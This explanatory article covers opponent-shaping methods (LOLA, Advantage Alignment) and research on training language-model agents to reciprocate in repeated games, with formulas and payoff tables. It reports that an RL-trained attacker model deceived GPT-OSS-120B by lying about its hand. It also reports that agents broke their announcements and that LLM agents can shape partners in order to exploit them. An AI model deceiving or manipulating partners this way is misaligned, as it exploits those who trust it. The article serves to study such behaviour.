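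Payoff gaps were much smaller in the other five games, because agents that broke their announcements gained less there at the expense of agents that believed them. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and they may use announcements differently.

### Learning that takes the partner's learning into account

Developers could try to train better behaviour into an agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such learners usually end up defecting, because neither accounts for how its own behaviour affects what the other learns. Methods that account for this effect are called opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first, known as LOLA.

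Let θ₁ and θ₂ be numbers that determine the two players' strategies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA instead adjusts θ₁ to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the partner's expected next learning step, and η controls its size. LOLA therefore changes θ₁ in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

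The first term is ordinary learning. The second is the product of how much the agent would gain from a change in its partner's strategy and how much the agent's own strategy affects the partner's incentive to make that change.

For example, suppose the partner cooperates at random half the time. The agent never cooperates after a defection, and cooperates with probability *c* after the partner cooperates. If *c* is now 1/2, the usual payoffs give

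−0.75 + η × 3 × 3

Raising *c* gives the partner more, so the first term is negative and an ordinary learner lowers *c*. But a higher *c* also gives the partner more reason to cooperate, so LOLA raises *c* if η is greater than 1/12.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06. Pairs of ordinary learners did so 20.8% of the time and averaged −1.98. When LOLA met an ordinary learner, it earned −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners, but LOLA gained more than its partner.

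Foerster and colleagues also tried to exploit LOLA with a learner that anticipated LOLA's learning steps. This learner earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 it would have earned by using LOLA too. They warned that a partner that searched more widely for weaknesses might still exploit LOLA.

*COLA* (2022) describes LOLA's behaviour as "arrogant" because each LOLA agent assumes it can shape its partner without adapting in return, which is a poor assumption when the partner also uses LOLA. In Chicken, the learner that shapes its partner more strongly can become a bully (see the section on bargaining). *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* reports that LOLA often fails to learn reciprocity when neural networks represent the strategies.

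### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) derived a simpler method. A move's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than the player expected on average in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes moves with positive advantages more likely. Advantage Alignment assumes that the partner tends to choose moves that earn it more, so the agent can influence the partner by changing what the partner's moves earn.

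The method replaces the agent's own advantage in round *t*, A₁(*t*), with

A₁(*t*) + βδ × [δA₁(*t* − 1) + δ²A₁(*t* − 2) + …] × A₂(*t*)

A₂(*t*) is the partner's advantage, δ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the effect. The sum in brackets measures how well recent rounds went for the agent. Training favours moves that help the partner if those rounds went well, and moves that hurt the partner if they went badly.

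Suppose β = 1 and δ = 0.9, and the agent considers a move that costs it 1 and gives its partner 2. If the previous round went 2 points better than expected and earlier rounds went as expected, the formula gives

−1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) × 2 = 2.24

Training then makes the move more likely. If the previous round went 2 points worse than expected, the result is −4.24, and training makes the move less likely.

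Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, LOLA's update also contains products of the two players' advantages. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, their agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups that adds up the effects on all the other players.

Duque and colleagues also proved that the extra term disappears at any Nash equilibrium, so it does not disturb players who are already cooperating in equilibrium. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the term does not move learners out of it.

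An agent can also use shaping to exploit its partners. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents can influence how their partners learn just by interacting with them, either to gain an advantage or to encourage cooperation.

### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, first tested what ordinary reinforcement learning does to language models. They trained several open models, including ones from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, against copies of themselves in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing items. Every model ended up greedy in all three games, although all of them had started out more cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

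In Trust-and-Split, one of the games, two players divide ten coins each round. Their hands in rock, paper, scissors determine which of them values each coin at 10 and which at 1, but each player sees only its own hand. They exchange messages, and then each says how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests.

The players do best together when they are honest and give all ten coins to whoever values them more, which earns each player an average of 50. A player that always asks for all ten coins gets at least five of them, so its security value is 27.5. After ordinary training, the models told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

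Piche and colleagues next trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, with Advantage Alignment. They also trained unconditional cooperators by rewarding them for the two players' combined payoff. The table shows average payoffs over eight training runs:

| Agent | Partner | Agent earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
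| Aligned | Aligned | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Aligned | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Aligned | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

With a greedy partner, the aligned agent earns only 1.3 less than its security value. The greedy partner earns 30.0, less than the 41.6 it could have earned as a copy of the aligned agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the aligned agent, like tit-for-tat, loses to a permanent defector only because it cooperates in the first round.

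However, the aligned agent partly exploits unconditional cooperators, which earn 37.1 with it but 49.9 with each other. Two of the eight training runs failed and produced greedy agents. These runs may explain part of the exploitation, since a cooperator earns only 17.5 with a fully greedy agent.

### Attackers trained against a fixed model

Tests against ready-made greedy partners can miss weaknesses that a partner would find by searching for them. Piche and colleagues therefore trained attackers by keeping one model fixed and using ordinary reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B to earn as much as possible against it.

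The first target was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, with its reasoning set to low effort. After about 50 training steps, the attacker began to exploit it in Trust-and-Split, and the gap between their payoffs kept growing. Sometimes the attacker held scissors against rock but claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this claim, although it had the information to reject it. Another attacker had similar success against GPT-5 nano in a single run.

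Against the aligned agent, the attacker learned to cooperate. The aligned agent punished greedy requests and returned to cooperation when its partner did, so cooperating was the most profitable response the attacker found.

This is better evidence of resistance to exploitation than a good score against partners that don't adapt, but it shows only that one kind of attacker failed. LAFF, the algorithm discussed in the previous section, has a proof that covers a class of exploitative partners. Piche and colleagues offer no such worst-case guarantee, and their attackers had only a small model to work with.

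The training requires both players' rewards, although the finished agent needs to see only what an ordinary player sees. Without the Advantage Alignment term, training led to mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with an average payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.96. In the item-dividing game without messages, the agents became greedy unless they practised against older versions of themselves.

Instructing an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games. The training may also not transfer easily between models. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.
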